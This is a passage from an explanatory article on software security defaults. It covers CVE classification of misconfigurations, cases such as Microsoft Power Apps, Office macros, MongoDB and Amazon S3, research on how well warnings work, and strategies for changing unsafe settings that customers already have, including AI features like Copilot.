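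| ServiceNow agents that can recruit one another | Arguably yes | It was the default, and ServiceNow had to make its documentation clearer afterwards |

The rules also allow for something safe becoming a vulnerability over time. Their examples include encryption that faster computers have made easy to break. A new AI feature isn't among the examples, but it can change an old setting's effect in much the same way.

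The vendor usually makes the first decision, because many vendors assign the numbers for their own products. Someone who disagrees can dispute the result. Under the rules, the assigning organisation should lean towards giving a number if it can't reach a clear decision, and should not refuse one just because the product is a cloud service or uses AI.

### Who fixes it and who hears about it

A flaw with a CVE number gets more attention than a misconfiguration. The vendor is expected to publish information about it, customers' scanning tools can look for the number, and the US government can add it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The CVE rules recommend public disclosure whenever someone other than the vendor has to act. If the vendor decides the problem is a customer's misconfiguration, it may just edit a help page.

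Microsoft Power Apps showed the difference in 2021. Organisations use Power Apps to build websites with forms and lists, and a customer could publish a list as a data feed for other programs. Anyone could read the whole feed unless the customer switched on a separate control called table permissions.

UpGuard, a security company, found the first exposed feed in May and reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Microsoft closed the case five days later, saying the behaviour was "by design". UpGuard then had to find and warn the affected organisations itself. It contacted 47, including American Airlines, New York City and the state of Indiana, and counted 38 million exposed records. Some contained social security numbers or details of COVID-19 vaccination appointments. Microsoft had also exposed some of its own data, as Google later did with its own map keys.

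Microsoft's first answer had some basis, because its documentation had warned customers about this setting. But 47 organisations, including Microsoft itself, had made the same mistake. UpGuard argued that when so many customers make the same mistake, the vendor should change the product. Microsoft did so that summer, turning table permissions on by default for new sites and releasing a tool to check existing ones.

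A CVE number mainly affects who learns of the danger, which matters a great deal to a customer who could have fixed the setting in a few minutes. Like Google's internal bug rating, a CVE number doesn't determine legal responsibility.

### Do safer defaults work?

Some of the best figures come from Microsoft, which reported in 2022 that organisations with its "security defaults", the MFA and other protections it turns on for new business customers, suffered 80% fewer account compromises than its customers overall. Most of these organisations left the protections on. By contrast, only 22% of the organisations using Microsoft's sign-in service had strong authentication at the end of 2021, although it had been available for years. The 80% figure comes from the vendor and doesn't compare similar customers, since new organisations may be smaller or attract fewer attackers, but even a much smaller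 effect would be worthwhile.

A change to Microsoft Office gives a clearer before-and-after measurement. Criminals often hid malware in macros, small programs inside documents. Microsoft announced in late 2021 and early 2022 that it would block the riskiest macros by default. Proofpoint, an email security company, found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. But attackers switched to some other file types that got around the block, and their use of these rose by nearly 175%.

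Customers can also undo a safe default when they are in a hurry to make something work. Older versions of MongoDB, a popular database, accepted connections from the whole internet by default, while newer versions accepted them only from the same computer. In December 2015 John Matherly, who runs the search engine Shodan, found at least 35,000 MongoDB databases open to anyone without a password. Many ran the newer versions, so Matherly concluded that their owners had loosened the setting. Some had probably copied an old configuration file without thinking.

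### How many customers act on a warning?

Researchers have tested warnings more rigorously than defaults. After the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues emailed some operators of vulnerable servers and delayed the email to others. Over about a week, 39.5% of those they had warned fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the rest. The emails helped, but most recipients still had not fixed the flaw, even though newspapers had covered it for weeks.

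In a 2019 Dutch study, Orçun Çetin and colleagues worked with an internet provider to test ways of warning customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider emailed some customers, left others alone, and cut a third group off from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem. Within two weeks, 92% of the infections in the third group were gone, while the emails made no measurable difference compared with doing nothing. The study was small, and many infections disappeared without any warning because restarting a device removes Mirai, but the gap between email and interruption is still large.

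A deadline can work nearly as well as an interruption. In 2023 GitHub began requiring code contributors to use two-factor authentication. It gave them 45 days to enable it, then restricted the accounts of those who hadn't until they did. GitHub reported that 95% of the contributors it asked that year complied. They needed their accounts for work, so they had a stronger reason to act than the owner of a forgotten map key.

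In the earlier cost example, a notice was better value than a block only if about 74% of customers responded. These results suggest that an ordinary email is unlikely to get that response rate, but a notice followed by a loss of service might.

### What to do about settings already in place

Changing the default for new customers is the easiest reform because it breaks nothing. Amazon did this with S3, its file storage service. S3's storage areas, called buckets, had always been private by default, but customers kept making them public by mistake and leaking data. Amazon began emailing the owners of public buckets in 2017, and in 2018 it added a master switch that overrides other settings to block public access. Since April 2023, that switch has been on for every new bucket. Amazon left existing buckets alone, partly for the good reason that many hold website images or research data their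 owners want everyone to see.

That approach takes time to work. Suppose a million old keys have an unsafe setting and their owners retire 10% of the remaining keys each year. After five years, about 590,000 are still in use. If the vendor launches an AI feature during those years, the new default does not protect the old keys that remain.

| Approach | What happens to old settings | Who is most likely to suffer | Example |
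|---|---|---|---|
| Leave old customers alone | They stay open until somebody notices | Customers who have forgotten the setting, and people whose data it exposes | Amazon S3 |
| Notice with a deadline | They close on a set date unless the customer objects | Customers who rely on the setting and miss the notice | Microsoft's security defaults |
| Immediate block | They close at once | Customers who rely on the setting, however careful they are | Google's first blocks on exposed keys |

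In 2022, Microsoft extended its security defaults to older customers that had never changed their security settings, a group with about 60 million accounts. Their administrators saw a prompt when they signed in and could postpone the change for 14 days or refuse it. If they did nothing by the deadline, Microsoft switched the protections on, so organisations were protected even if their administrators never read their email.

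Blocking a feature without enough preparation can backfire. In July 2022, Microsoft temporarily reversed its block on Office macros after users complained, then restored it later that month with clearer instructions. A company that relies on a macro for its monthly accounts has good reason to complain if the file stops working overnight, and the consequences for a hospital could be much worse. The affected customers may have done nothing wrong, and if a vendor ignores their problems, people will look for ways around the next safeguard.

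A vendor can reduce disruption to customers by checking who uses the old setting. Microsoft did this when it retired an old sign-in method for its email service. The method sent a password with every request and didn't support MFA. Microsoft first switched it off for customers who weren't using it. In October 2022 it began switching it off for the others, with a week's notice, and let those who weren't ready turn it back on once, until the end of the year. Google similarly blocked dormant unrestricted keys before the rest, and Snowflake changed its default for new accounts before it set dates for existing ones.

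The best approach therefore depends on what would break. Blocking Gemini access for a map key that has never called Gemini would break nothing, so Google can do it immediately.

Overshared files need more care, because staff may be using them. But Microsoft can already hide a SharePoint site from Copilot without changing who may open its files. It could ask the owner of each site that is open to all staff to confirm within 30 days that Copilot should search it, and hide the site if nobody replies. If the holiday calendar disappeared from Copilot's answers, somebody would soon complain and have it restored, while a forgotten payroll sheet would probably stay hidden.
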